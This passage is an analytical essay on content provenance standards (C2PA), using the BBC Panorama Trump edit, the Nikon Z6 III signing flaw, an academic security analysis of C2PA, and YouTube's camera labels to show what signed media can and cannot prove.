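| The same, with a link to the full recording | What Trump said in between |

The second row already contradicts the impression of "a single continuous section" for which the BBC apologised. But the same entry, "clips joined", would have appeared for both the harmless swap and the join that led to two executives losing their jobs. It would also have appeared in many other places. A documentary that cuts every six seconds on average contains 600 cuts an hour, and nearly all of them are harmless.

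Editing software can record that two clips were joined at a certain frame. Whether the join changes the meaning depends on what the speaker meant, what was cut between the clips and what the audience will assume. People who know all the facts may still disagree. According to Shah, BBC News thought the edit conveyed the speech's message. A producer who believed that could have entered "condensed for length" in the manifest in good faith.

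Times in the original are more informative, because software can calculate with them. Suppose that two neighbouring clips come from one recording, that the first ends at time *e* in that recording, and that the second begins at time *b*. The gap is

*g* = *b* − *e*.

The gap *g* is zero if the editor cut nothing and negative if the editor put later words first. The small swap in the *Panorama* sequence has a negative gap of some seconds, while the join between the walk and the fight has a gap of about 55 minutes. A checking tool could list every join inside a speech with a gap of more than a minute in either direction, and would have caught the walk-to-fight join.

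The size of the gap is only a rough guide to whether an edit misleads. Cutting "not" from "I did not take the money" reverses the meaning but leaves a gap of perhaps a quarter of a second, while a fair summary of a long speech may need several gaps of twenty minutes. A tool of this sort would give a reporter a short list of places to look, but a programme with no long gaps could still mislead.

Young and colleagues recommend that media-checking sites consider showing where in a file the edits occur, with thumbnails of the source material when possible. They also want social media platforms to keep these details and let users download them. Thumbnails would help with a photograph in which somebody has pasted a tank into a quiet street, but a viewer of edited speech needs the words and the times they were spoken. For the *Panorama* sequence, thumbnails would have shown two pictures of the same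 man giving the same speech.

Someone watching *Panorama* on a television set would not have seen even a perfect edit history. A narrator saying "nearly an hour later, he said" would have alerted them to the cut, and a visible break between the clips might have too. In *The error at the heart of Trump's BBC attack*, Ball points out that Prescott's memo, which set off the scandal, ran Trump's promise to walk to the Capitol straight into the later words "peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard", without an ellipsis to show the cut. *Panorama*'s splice made the speech sound more violent than it was and Prescott's made it sound gentler, though both used only Trump's words, or something very close to them.

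### A link to the whole speech

The last row of the table is the most useful because it lets other people judge the edit. With the full recording and two timestamps, a reporter could have compared *Panorama*'s version with the original in a few minutes. Somebody would have to keep the full recording online and maintain the link to it, because the signed programme would not usually contain that recording.

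Trump gave this speech in January 2021, a month before the C2PA coalition began and years before camcorders could sign video to its standard, so no C2PA manifest from the moment of filming can exist. A news agency with the recording in its archive could still sign it today. The signature would prove that the recording had not changed since it was signed, but viewers would have to trust the agency that it had not been changed before then. They would have more reason to trust it if several organizations that had filmed the speech independently each signed their own recording and the recordings agreed.

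The need to protect witnesses hardly applies to a president speaking to a large public crowd. A newsroom that normally strips the provenance chain before publishing a video could make an exception for speeches, press conferences and court hearings that are already public.

A link might not have changed much in 2024, however. The speech was easy to find, yet *Panorama*'s edit went a year without becoming a public controversy. Mulvaney caught the *Newsnight* edit in 2022 because he knew the speech. Very few viewers would watch 55 minutes of it to check a 12-second clip, even with a link. But only one person has to compare the clip with the speech and publish the comparison, and a link with exact times makes that more likely.

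The British charity Full Fact used the same kind of comparison in *Video appearing to show BBC reporter caught on hot mic*, this time checking a clip against the original BBC report. The clip circulated after a meeting between Trump and Ukraine's President Zelensky and seemed to catch BBC staff making a crude joke on air. Full Fact found the full-length report on YouTube, with the same banner on the screen, and in it the presenter carried on talking about the meeting without interruption. Somebody had added fake audio to a copy, and the BBC confirmed that the clip was fake.

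Here a signature would have shown which version the BBC had made. In the *Panorama* case, the misleading version was the BBC's own.

### Old war footage with a new caption

In wartime, people often pass off old footage as new, which requires no editing. The following example is invented, but it uses the dates of two real conflicts. On 14 June 2025, while Israel and Iran are exchanging strikes, a news agency films a burning fuel depot in Iran, signs the clip with a time-stamp and publishes it. On 2 March 2026, two days after the start of a new war on Iran, somebody posts the same genuine footage, now 261 days old, with the caption "Tehran tonight".

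If the agency's manifest is still attached, its time-stamp disproves the caption. The caption dates the footage to March 2026, but the time-stamp is from June 2025, and nobody can sign footage before it exists.

A time-stamp can show that footage is old, but not that it is new. If *s* is the same as *c* or later, the time-stamp does not show how old the footage is. Somebody could take an unsigned copy of the old clip, sign it on 2 March 2026 and get a valid time-stamp for that day. To know that footage is new, a viewer would need the recording date from a camera that signed the clip as it filmed, and would have to trust the camera's clock.

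A signed location would show that the caption is false if the depot were outside Tehran, but not if it were in Tehran, because then only the date would be false.

The first publisher's name is less direct evidence but often more useful to a journalist, who can look up the agency's original report, read its caption and call the picture desk. This too depends on the agency's manifest surviving. If someone has stripped the manifest and signed the clip again, the only name left may be the reposter's.

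None of these facts helps a viewer who doesn't see them. Suppose the platform puts a small icon on the clip, from which viewers learn only that a camera recorded the scene and nobody has altered it since. Both statements are true, but they make the caption "Tehran tonight" more believable. If the platform instead printed "First signed 14 June 2025" directly under the caption, with no change to the manifest, anyone who read both lines could see that something was wrong. Putting the date behind a click would help researchers, but most people scrolling past would never see it.

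Showing the time-stamp's date on every signed video is probably better than warning viewers about old footage. People have many honest reasons to post old footage, such as marking an anniversary or comparing a recent attack with an earlier one, and software that flagged every difference between the time-stamp and the date of posting would flag all of these posts. A date shown in the same place on every signed video would let viewers see that old footage is not from "tonight", without suggesting that the person who posted it did anything wrong.

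### Evidence for a judgement

Advocates of provenance can fairly reply that they never promised to certify truth. In *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which a record low of 28% of Americans expressed a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, and they don't expect provenance to restore that trust. People's beliefs also depend on emotion, temperament and what they think of the brand, among other things. They argue that provenance has become necessary infrastructure for making digital content "more transparent and defensible". On this view, the hypothetical signature on *Panorama* would have done its job by establishing who published the film and that the file was intact.

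The reply accurately describes what the technology is for, but the evidence is useful only if it bears on the point in dispute. The dispute over the war clip is entirely about its date, which a signed date would settle. The dispute over the doctored BBC clip is about which version the BBC broadcast, and a signature settles that too. For *Panorama*, everyone agrees who broadcast the film and which words Trump spoke. The dispute is about what those words meant once they were edited together, and a signature on the programme does almost nothing to resolve it.

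Newsrooms treat authentication and verification as separate jobs. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), which came out of a workshop that the Princeton centre ran with New York University's journalism department, uses "authentication" only for checking an item's provenance and "verification" for checking whether the item shows what it is said to show. An item that passes one check still has to pass the other. The guide also advises newsrooms to combine several tools at different stages of their work, because they shouldn't expect any single tool to sort real from fake.

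A verification desk that received the "Tehran tonight" clip without a manifest would probably start by searching the web for earlier copies of its frames. An upload from June 2025 would disprove the caption for the same reason the time-stamp does, although the desk would be relying on a website's record of the upload date. The desk could compare the buildings and skyline with satellite pictures to find the place, and look for other people's film of the same fire. It would also try to reach whoever shot the clip. A surviving manifest could replace the search for earlier copies with a check that takes a few seconds.

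A provenance label would not expose most of the other misleading captions. If a video of a fire at a fuel depot were captioned "Missile hits fuel depot", with the right city and day, all the signed data would be consistent with the caption, but the fire could still have been an accident. To find the cause, a reporter needs witnesses, debris, damage patterns or official records, and must judge which of them to believe.

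The *Panorama* sequence needed a different check, on the newsroom's own work. Before broadcast, somebody who had not cut the film needed to compare the twelve seconds with a transcript of the speech and ask whether Trump would have recognised the sentence as his. The producers did not need to establish where the footage came from or whether Trump had said the words.

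## A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

Every assertion in the imagined *Panorama* manifest could have been true, but a camera can also sign a false account of where a picture came from. In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a photographer who tests cameras, got his Nikon Z6 III to put a valid Content Credential on an AI-generated image without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography.

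### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added Content Credentials to the Z6 III on 27 August 2025, in version 2.00 of the camera's firmware (its built-in software). A new online service, the Nikon Authenticity Service, provided the certificates. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy.

A week later, in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), Horshack described a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. The mode can use a stored image file, and the camera did not check whether it had taken that image. It signed the merged result as its own photograph.

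For his first test, Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack" with a second Z6 III that had no certificate, and the camera with the certificate signed the picture. Later that month he got the same camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack attributed the pug's purple tint to a rough conversion that he had not had time to improve, so the tint was not evidence of a safeguard in the camera.

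A validator checking the pug picture would have correctly found that the file was unchanged and had a valid signature from a camera that Nikon had certified. But the credential wrongly identified the picture as a photograph taken by that camera. Nobody at Nikon had lied, and only the person using the camera knew that it had not taken the picture.

The case concerns still pictures. Nikon's manual describes the feature as recording provenance information "on photos", and a camcorder might not have the same bug. The wider problem also applies to video, because a camcorder signs whatever data reaches its signing software. A thief can use a stolen key to sign a video as easily as a photo, and anyone can film a screen. The standard's rules on certificates, revocation and time-stamps cover both photos and video.

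### Withdrawing the certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only stopped more cameras from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing unless its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would delete the certificate.

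Around 19 September, Nikon emailed the registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied even to genuine pictures. Nikon had little choice, because nothing in a manifest distinguished them from forgeries made with Horshack's method.

At first the revocation had little effect. Horshack found that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed the settings. When he forced a check, his pictures failed validation, as they should have. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

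The tools were following a deliberate design. C2PA explains in its security notes that a signer can fetch its certificate's status when it signs, so that a viewer's software doesn't have to check it later. The manifest can then remain valid indefinitely, even if the issuer later revokes the certificate. This makes sense for a key that was safe at signing and stolen a year later. But the Z6 III was unsafe from the first day, and if it had fetched its certificate's status while signing the pug picture, the status would have been "good". Catching such a picture requires the issuer to backdate the revocation to the camera's launch and the validator to check the certificate's current status.

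The service was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The next firmware, version 2.01, came out in October 2026. The list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) includes several fixes for burst photography but does not mention Content Credentials.

### Stolen keys

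Horshack needed his certified camera for every forgery, but a forger with a copy of the camera's private key could sign any file on a laptop. The security firm ElcomSoft had already extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras that used older authentication systems, according to *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), a proposal for a more secure camera.

Secure hardware is a good defence against this. A special chip creates the private key and never releases it. The camera's software sends the chip something to sign and gets back a signature, so even someone who has copied all the software does not have the key. Google's Pixel 10 phones work this way, as Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain. Before Google issues a certificate, it also checks evidence from the phone's hardware that:

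- the phone is genuine and started up with an approved version of Android;
- the request comes from the real camera app;
- the chip itself created the key.

C2PA assigns one of two assurance levels to each product that signs media. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the level as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs "reflect its intended behavior". *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate issuer SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible and Level 2 as more rigorous about security. The Pixel camera app has reached Level 2. The signing certificate records the level, so a validator could show it to viewers.

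The Pixel 10 uses each key for only one picture. This protects privacy, because nobody can link two photographs by their keys, and it limits what a thief gains from stealing one key. But it may make revocation harder. If someone found a way to misuse a phone, Google could refuse it new certificates, but it's hard to see how Google would identify the phone's existing ones, because it designed them to be unlinkable.

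### Pictures that did not come from the sensor

A secure chip signs what the camera's software gives it. In the Nikon case, a genuine camera running Nikon's released software supplied the wrong picture. Checks like Google's would have caught a counterfeit camera app, but not this fault, because the software was genuine.

To prevent this, the camera's software developers have to list every route by which a picture can reach the signing step, including obscure menu options, and decide what the camera may truthfully sign in each case. Nikon could have disabled signing in multiple-exposure mode. Or it could have had the camera record the stored file as an ingredient with no manifest of its own, as an editing program can do with a witness's phone clip. A validator could then have shown viewers that part of the picture came from an unknown source.

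Jang describes another weak point that good software does not remove. In most cameras and phones, the connection from the sensor to the processor is unencrypted, and nothing checks that the data comes from the sensor. Someone who opened the device could attach other hardware and feed in a video, which the processor would treat as the sensor's own. As Jang puts it, an app's signature can show only that the app "received these pixels and is now signing them".

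In Jang's remedy, the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then attaches to each frame a code that an outsider can't compute, and numbers the frames so that nobody can replay old ones. A protected part of the processor checks the codes, processes the picture and signs it. Carmakers have a similar need, since a driver-assistance system must not act on a false camera picture. An industry standard for secure camera connections already exists. Lynch and Hanna write that Google is working with C2PA on higher assurance levels that would extend protection deeper into the hardware.

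### A camera pointed at a screen

Even if the key cannot leave the chip, the software has no flaws, and every frame comes from the sensor, a forger can still play a fake video on a good screen and film it. The camera did record those frames through its lens, at the time stated in the manifest. Every assertion in the manifest may be true, including "captured by a camera", and a viewer will still be deceived.

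The idea goes back to at least May 2011, when a reader commented on Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* (2011), a post about the failure of Nikon's earlier system. The reader asked whether one could feed a picture into the lens from a high-resolution display.

Secure hardware does not help here, because Jang's chain of protection begins when light strikes the sensor. The sensor measures how much light arrives at each point. It does not record whether that light came from a burning building or from a picture of one. If a screen sent exactly the same light into the lens as a burning building would, the camera would record and sign the same data.

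Real screens may flicker, show reflections or leave patterns where their pixels interfere with the camera's, and they cannot match the brightness of the sun. The software engineer Sean Goedecke supposes that a forger would have to take care to make a photographed screen look like a real scene. But finding such traces means judging the picture itself, as people did before there were signatures, and compression can remove the traces.

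#### Measuring depth

A camera that measures distance has a better chance of exposing a filmed screen. C2PA's standard includes an assertion for a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. In a street, a parked car may be 4 metres from the camera and the houses behind it 30. A screen is flat. If *Z* is the distance, measured along the direction the camera faces, to whatever appears at position (*x*, *y*) in the picture, then for any flat surface, tilted or not,

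1/*Z* = *ax* + *by* + *c*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the same all over the picture. For a screen squarely facing the camera at 60 centimetres, *a* and *b* are zero and *Z* is 0.6 metres everywhere. Software could find the values that fit a depth map best and see how much of the scene departs from them. Most of a real street would not fit, but a filmed screen would.

The distances help even when the scene is too far away for the phone to measure its depth. A phone can estimate distance from the shift between the views of two lenses. With lenses one centimetre apart and a focal length equal to 3,000 pixels, an object 60 centimetres away shifts by 50 pixels, while an object 100 metres away shifts by only 0.3 pixels. The phone could therefore detect that a supposed fire on the horizon was within arm's reach, even though it could not map the depth of a real one.

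The phone has to measure the distances independently, though, because some software estimates depth from the image alone and would find convincing depth in a street scene playing on a screen. A flat result doesn't prove fraud, since posters and documents are flat. A forger with more money could also put real objects and actors in front of a large screen, or stage the whole event in a real street, where every measurement would be correct.

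Other sensors can also make forgery harder without ruling it out. If a fake video shakes like handheld footage while the camera's motion sensors show that the camera was still, the mismatch suggests a forgery, but the forger can choose a fake that doesn't shake. A signed location would force the forger to carry the screen to the right town or fool the camera's satellite receiver.

How much this matters depends on who might want to fake the clip. Let *g* be the share of genuine clips of some kind that have a valid camera signature, and *f* the share of fakes that do. A valid signature multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by *g*/*f*. If *g* is 30% and few forgers bother to get a signature, so that *f* is 0.3%, the odds rise a hundredfold. If the clip could change the course of a war, and forgers work hard enough to raise *f* to 15%, the odds only double. These figures are invented, but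 a camera signature is clearly stronger evidence on a holiday video than on one that a government would pay to fake.

### A security analysis of the standard

The Nikon case also appears in a much wider investigation, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz runs a photo-analysis service and has been examining C2PA's work since 2021.

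Golaszewski and colleagues studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, through which C2PA approves products. They also tested Google's Pixel 10 camera and built a formal model, which describes mathematically the messages that pass between the signer, the time-stamping authority and the validator. Researchers use software to search such models for ways an attacker could leave two honest parties with conflicting information.

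They judged the system against five security goals. By their reading, C2PA claims to meet only the first two, but they consider the other three essential for any such system.

| Goal | What it requires | A main reason they found it unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credential | Validators may accept a revoked key |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the hashed part of the file | Validators may accept a revoked key |
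| Time-stamp agreement | Signer and validator agree on the time | An attacker can replace the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists agree | Approved tools contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file | Some parts lie outside the hash |

The verdict on the first two goals depends on an attacker having a compromised key and the validator not checking for revocation. Two months earlier, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a talk on the same research, stated that C2PA does achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. In the formal model, signer and validator agreed on the assertions. Someone without a compromised key still cannot alter the broadcaster's flood clip and keep the broadcaster's signature on it. But the Z6 III showed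 that keys can be open to misuse within a week of a product's launch.

#### Revoked certificates

Golaszewski and colleagues ran Horshack's picture through two approved validators. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed the user that the certificate had been revoked. The team says the revocation happened in November 2025 and the Adobe result came more than six months later. But Nikon had announced the revocation in September, and Horshack's pictures already failed a forced check that month.

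C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is asking the issuer about a particular certificate, which can reveal that someone is looking at a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the standard forbids a more private method, in which the issuer publishes a list of all revoked certificates. A validator can download the whole list without revealing which file it is checking. Their case is strong on this point, because allowing the lists would largely remove C2PA's reason for making the check optional.

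#### Replaceable time-stamps

An outside authority issues a time-stamp that refers to the signature, but the signed data does not refer to the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can therefore replace the time-stamp without the signer's key. Validators displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the present time, so a replacement time-stamp from one will normally be later than the original. In the earlier example, a news agency filmed and signed a clip of a burning fuel depot on 14 June 2025. Somebody who wanted to pass the clip off as new could attach a replacement time-stamp from 2 March 2026. If the agency's certificate had not expired by then, the clip would have the agency's valid signature and a date that matched the caption "Tehran tonight". A time-stamp like this still proves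 that the signature existed by that date, but a viewer who reads it as the date of signing may be wrong by months.

The team suggests putting evidence of the time inside an assertion, where the signature covers it. The standard already lets a signer state the signing time in the signed data, but this is optional and relies on the signer's honesty. A validator could compare the stated time with the time-stamp and warn the user if they differ greatly.

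#### Location outside the hash

The Pixel 10 Pro stored a photograph's GPS coordinates in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. C2PA allows such gaps so that people can remove private details later without breaking the signature, but this gap also lets a stranger insert a false location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the coordinates in a signed Pixel picture, and Proofmode Verify, an approved validator, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

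Leaving the location outside the hash is worse than including it without the signer vouching for it, because nobody can change a hashed location unnoticed after signing. Lynch and Hanna describe Google's system as signing JPEG photographs, so the test did not involve video, but a camcorder that left its coordinates outside the hash would have the same weakness. The team proposes extra signatures as a safer way to allow deletions.

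#### Approved tools that disagree

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that validators gave contradictory results on whether the same picture was AI-generated. The researchers cite several causes, including manifests that did not state which version of the standard they followed and rules that let a validator ignore malformed fields.

C2PA's conformance programme, which approves products, should prevent this, but according to Golaszewski and colleagues, approval depends largely on what applicants report about themselves. They also report that nobody examines a product's source code or how it functions, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. C2PA writes that the programme "guarantees interoperability", and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says it makes products behave "consistently and predictably".

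The Content Authenticity Initiative's account of the process partly supports them. An applicant signs a legal agreement, supplies evidence such as diagrams and documents, and answers questions from the programme's staff. Reviewers could learn from those documents that a key is badly protected, but they would probably miss a fault like Nikon's, which Horshack discovered by using the camera.

### Whether newsrooms and courts can rely on it

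Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but conclude that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They also object that signed files can stop validating within months when certificates expire, as happened to a picture from Arizona's state government. They want mandatory revocation checks, time-stamps that nobody can replace, protection for the whole file and independent audits of approved products.

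This advice seems right for courts. A lawyer who presents a signed video as proof should expect the other side to ask which validator checked it, whether that tool checked for revocation, and which parts of the file the hash did not cover. For journalism, the advice is sound if "rely" means accepting the signature as sufficient. A picture editor can also call the person who filmed a signed clip, ask for the rest of the footage and try a second validator, so a signature with known weaknesses is still useful to an editor. The weaknesses matter most to members of the public who see only an icon, because they can do none of this.

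C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. In February 2026, it presented version 2.3 of its standard as a release about live video, more file types and clearer editing histories. Golaszewski and colleagues write that it also adopted some of their suggestions, as did Google in the Pixel 10 Pro. Signers can now state in a manifest which version of the standard they followed, which addresses one of the team's complaints, but they don't have to. Version 2.3 also added another way to exclude parts of a file from the hash, contrary to the team's advice to protect the whole file.

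Version 2.4 followed in April 2026. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, it addresses none of their concerns. A validator can still meet the standard without checking whether the signer's certificate has been revoked.

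## YouTube's "captured with a camera" label, and videos that lose their record

The public is more likely to see the result of a camera's signature on a video platform than in a validator. YouTube has labeled some camera-signed videos since October 2024. Truepic, which makes authentication tools, supplied the first video to carry the label, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future*. The label reads "Captured with a camera". At launch, a sentence below it read "This content was captured using a camera or other recording device", according to The Independent's *YouTube now tells you if videos were ‘captured with a camera’*.

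### What a video needs to get the label

Viewers can find the label under "How this content was made" in the expanded description below the video. To get it, the creator must film with a camera or app that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard, and the sound and pictures must be unedited. YouTube adds the label if it detects the right metadata in the uploaded file. YouTube says the label means that the creator used this technology to verify where the video came from and to confirm that nobody had altered its sound or pictures.

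YouTube doesn't make clear which edits disqualify a video. It asks for no edits at all, but its list of edits to avoid includes only "significant alterations" and changes that break the chain of provenance or the file's compatibility with the standard. A creator who wants to trim two seconds from the start of a clip can't tell from this whether the video will still get the label. Even saving a file to a phone album that doesn't support version 2.1 of the standard may break the chain.

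On the strict reading, hardly any finished news report qualifies. The film that CBC/Radio-Canada made in Toronto has a complete chain of manifests, but it would fail because an editor cut it together from several sources. *Panorama* would have failed too, even if the BBC had signed it correctly. The rule excludes careful reports along with misleading splices, and it can't exclude an uncut shot that misleads because of where the camera pointed or when filming began.

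### The wording and the five questions

The five questions about a signed video apply to the label like this:

| Question | What the label offers a viewer |
|---|---|
| Is the file unchanged since signing? | YouTube's check of the uploaded file, which the viewer can't repeat |
| Which key signed it? | Nothing directly, though YouTube may name the signer |
| Who holds that key? | Usually the maker of a camera or app, not the person who filmed |
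| Are the signer's assertions true? | One assertion, repeated: a camera captured this |
| Is the content accurate? | Nothing |

The words "Captured with a camera" answer the fourth question, which cryptography can't settle. YouTube is passing on someone else's statement, and acknowledges that a third party, such as a camera manufacturer, makes the metadata. An "Info from" line can appear under the label to name that party. YouTube describes it as "the source that validated the information", which overstates what that party does. Nikon's Z6 III signed an AI-generated image of a pug as its own photograph, though neither the camera nor Nikon had validated anything about the image.

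YouTube calls filming a screen "air-gapping" and considers such a video ineligible for the label because it regards the picture on the screen as modified. But it leaves detection to the camera makers and warns that their methods may vary in the near term. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat display. A camera without such a check would sign a video of a screen, and YouTube would add the "captured with a camera" label, which would be literally true.

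A staged video can qualify for the label. Suppose two actors perform a shop robbery in a single take and upload it as "Robbery this morning". The video qualifies because a camera captured it and nobody edited it. The old clip of the burning fuel depot could also get the label under the caption "Tehran tonight", if the person reposting it had an original file with the manifest still attached. The signing date would show that the caption is false, but YouTube's help pages describe a line for the signer and don't mention one for the date.

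Google Photos presents Content Credentials more carefully than YouTube does. Its help page lists only one thing that Content Credentials don't do, which is tell you whether a photo or video is real or fake. Google Photos also separates a file's origin from its later history, so a clip can appear as "Media captured with a camera" and, on another line, as "Edited with non-AI tools". A clip cropped in Google Photos keeps its camera record, but on YouTube the same crop may remove the label, leaving viewers with no sign that the clip came from a camera.

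### How much detail to show

C2PA publishes advice for designers on displaying Content Credentials. In version 2.2 of this advice, C2PA recommends four levels of detail, each leading to the next:

- Level 1 is a small mark, such as the "cr" icon or a short phrase, showing that a record exists.
- Level 2 is a summary with the signer, the time-stamp if there is one, and how the file began.
- Level 3 is the whole history, including edits and ingredients.
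- Level 4 is the full technical data, usually in a separate tool for journalists, forensic experts and lawyers.

YouTube's label doesn't fit any of these levels neatly. Its wording would suit level 1, but C2PA wants a level 1 mark on a video to stay visible without getting in the way, for instance by fading during playback and returning when the viewer pauses. Viewers have to click to see YouTube's label. The "Info from" line belongs to level 2, but it lacks the time-stamp that C2PA recommends. C2PA's advice is not binding, and there are good reasons to keep a phone screen uncluttered, but a date would take up about as much room as the signer's name.

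C2PA's advice on records that have gone wrong is inconsistent. In one example, a photographer takes a signed picture and retouches it lightly in a program that doesn't support the standard. C2PA suggests that a level 3 display might still show the camera's original record, with the warning "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance". A few lines later, it recommends hiding a manifest, or replacing it with an error message, when its hard binding fails. But the light retouching makes the hard binding fail, just as adding a missile to the sky would.

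A forger could exploit the gentler option by painting a missile into a signed photograph and leaving the old manifest attached. A site that followed the first suggestion would then show the name of a real camera beside a fake picture, with a warning that sounds like a clerical matter. Hiding the record is safer against forgers, but it penalises photographers who only brightened the shadows. Only experiments with viewers can settle whether they take "incomplete" as a neutral fact or as an accusation.

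### Why most videos have no manifest

A video without a manifest may never have had one. As of December 2026, Sony's service for photographers covers only still pictures, although some of the company's cameras can sign video, including the camcorder in the BBC trial. Google's Pixel 10 began by signing JPEG photographs. In May 2026 Google announced that signed video would reach its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones within weeks, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Older phones and those of other makes may be unable to sign video without a separate app.

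The iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, has a photo mode called Reference Image, which signs pictures with Apple's own signature instead of relying on C2PA, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the hardware. The phone also obtains an earliest and a latest possible time for the picture, an improvement on C2PA's ordinary time-stamp, which sets only the latest. But the mode is for photographs, and the user has to choose it and restart the camera. Since YouTube's label depends on C2PA metadata, an Apple signature would not produce the label even on a video, unless YouTube changed its rules.

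A video may have no manifest because the person filming switched signing off. A video that starts with a manifest can lose it at any later stage. An editing program may drop it on import, or a messaging app may compress the file and keep only the sound and pictures. A manifest can also survive in a form that the next program can't read. Google Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, but C2PA has since released two more. Google Photos also doesn't read manifests that the signer keeps online instead of in the file.

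#### What platforms removed

In October 2025 the Washington Post tested the last stage. Its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the video to eight large social platforms with the default settings. The Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that none of them kept the record or let users see it.

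Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", was in the description, where viewers had to click to see it, and did not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which between them own YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, all sit on C2PA's steering committee. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time.

The Post tested one clip on one occasion, so its test can't show how often records are lost. It does show that a well-formed record from a major company, on a file nobody had tampered with, could vanish on every platform the reporters tried. The clip was synthetic, but that matters little, because a platform that discards the manifest of an AI video has no obvious reason to treat a camera's manifest better, although the Post did not test one.

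Nobody seems to have repeated the Post's test. The closest are two audits by Indicator, a publication about online deception, of how often platforms label AI content. Indicator didn't measure whether the platforms keep the content's record. In the first audit, in late 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

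Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit of more than 200 new images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. All but Instagram had improved since the first audit. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform. Some failures began before upload, because Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to its own AI tool's output.

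The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May 2026, after the Post's test, YouTube began to detect AI content automatically and label it where the creator had not. Creators can dispute the label unless the file's metadata shows that AI made the whole video. The AI label may now appear on the video player, while "Captured with a camera" remains in the description. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep and show provenance records where technically feasible.

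### What a missing label means

A missing label is not evidence of fakery. YouTube states this itself, though more narrowly: if the label is missing, that doesn't mean the content has modified sound or pictures. As with the BBC clips, the weight of a missing label depends on *p*, the share of genuine videos that have one. For camera footage on YouTube, *p* is the product of four smaller shares,

*p* = *d* × *c* × *e* × *u*,

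where *d* is the share of genuine videos that people film on a device able to sign them, *c* the share of those for which signing is on, *e* the share of those that then reach the platform unedited and with the manifest intact, and *u* the share of those to which the platform adds the label.

With made-up but not absurd values of 10%, 50%, 20% and 90%, *p* is 0.9%. If no fake ever gets the label, a missing label should raise a viewer's estimate of the chance that a video is fake from 50% to about 50.2%.

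If every phone signed its videos by default and YouTube missed none of them, *d*, *c* and *u* would all be 100%. Then *p* would equal *e*, which is still 20%, and the same viewer should move only to about 56%. People edit most of what they upload, if only to cut off the ends, so the no-edit rule limits how much a viewer can infer from a missing label. A display like the one in Google Photos, where an edited clip keeps its camera origin, would raise that limit.

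C2PA warns designers about the "implied truth effect": if a platform labels some AI content, people may assume that anything without a label is real. Google says this is why it doesn't sort media into "AI" and "not AI". It prefers to distinguish media that comes with verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't. This avoids the implied truth effect, but people may instead distrust media without such proof, which includes nearly all genuine footage.

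#### People who film abuses

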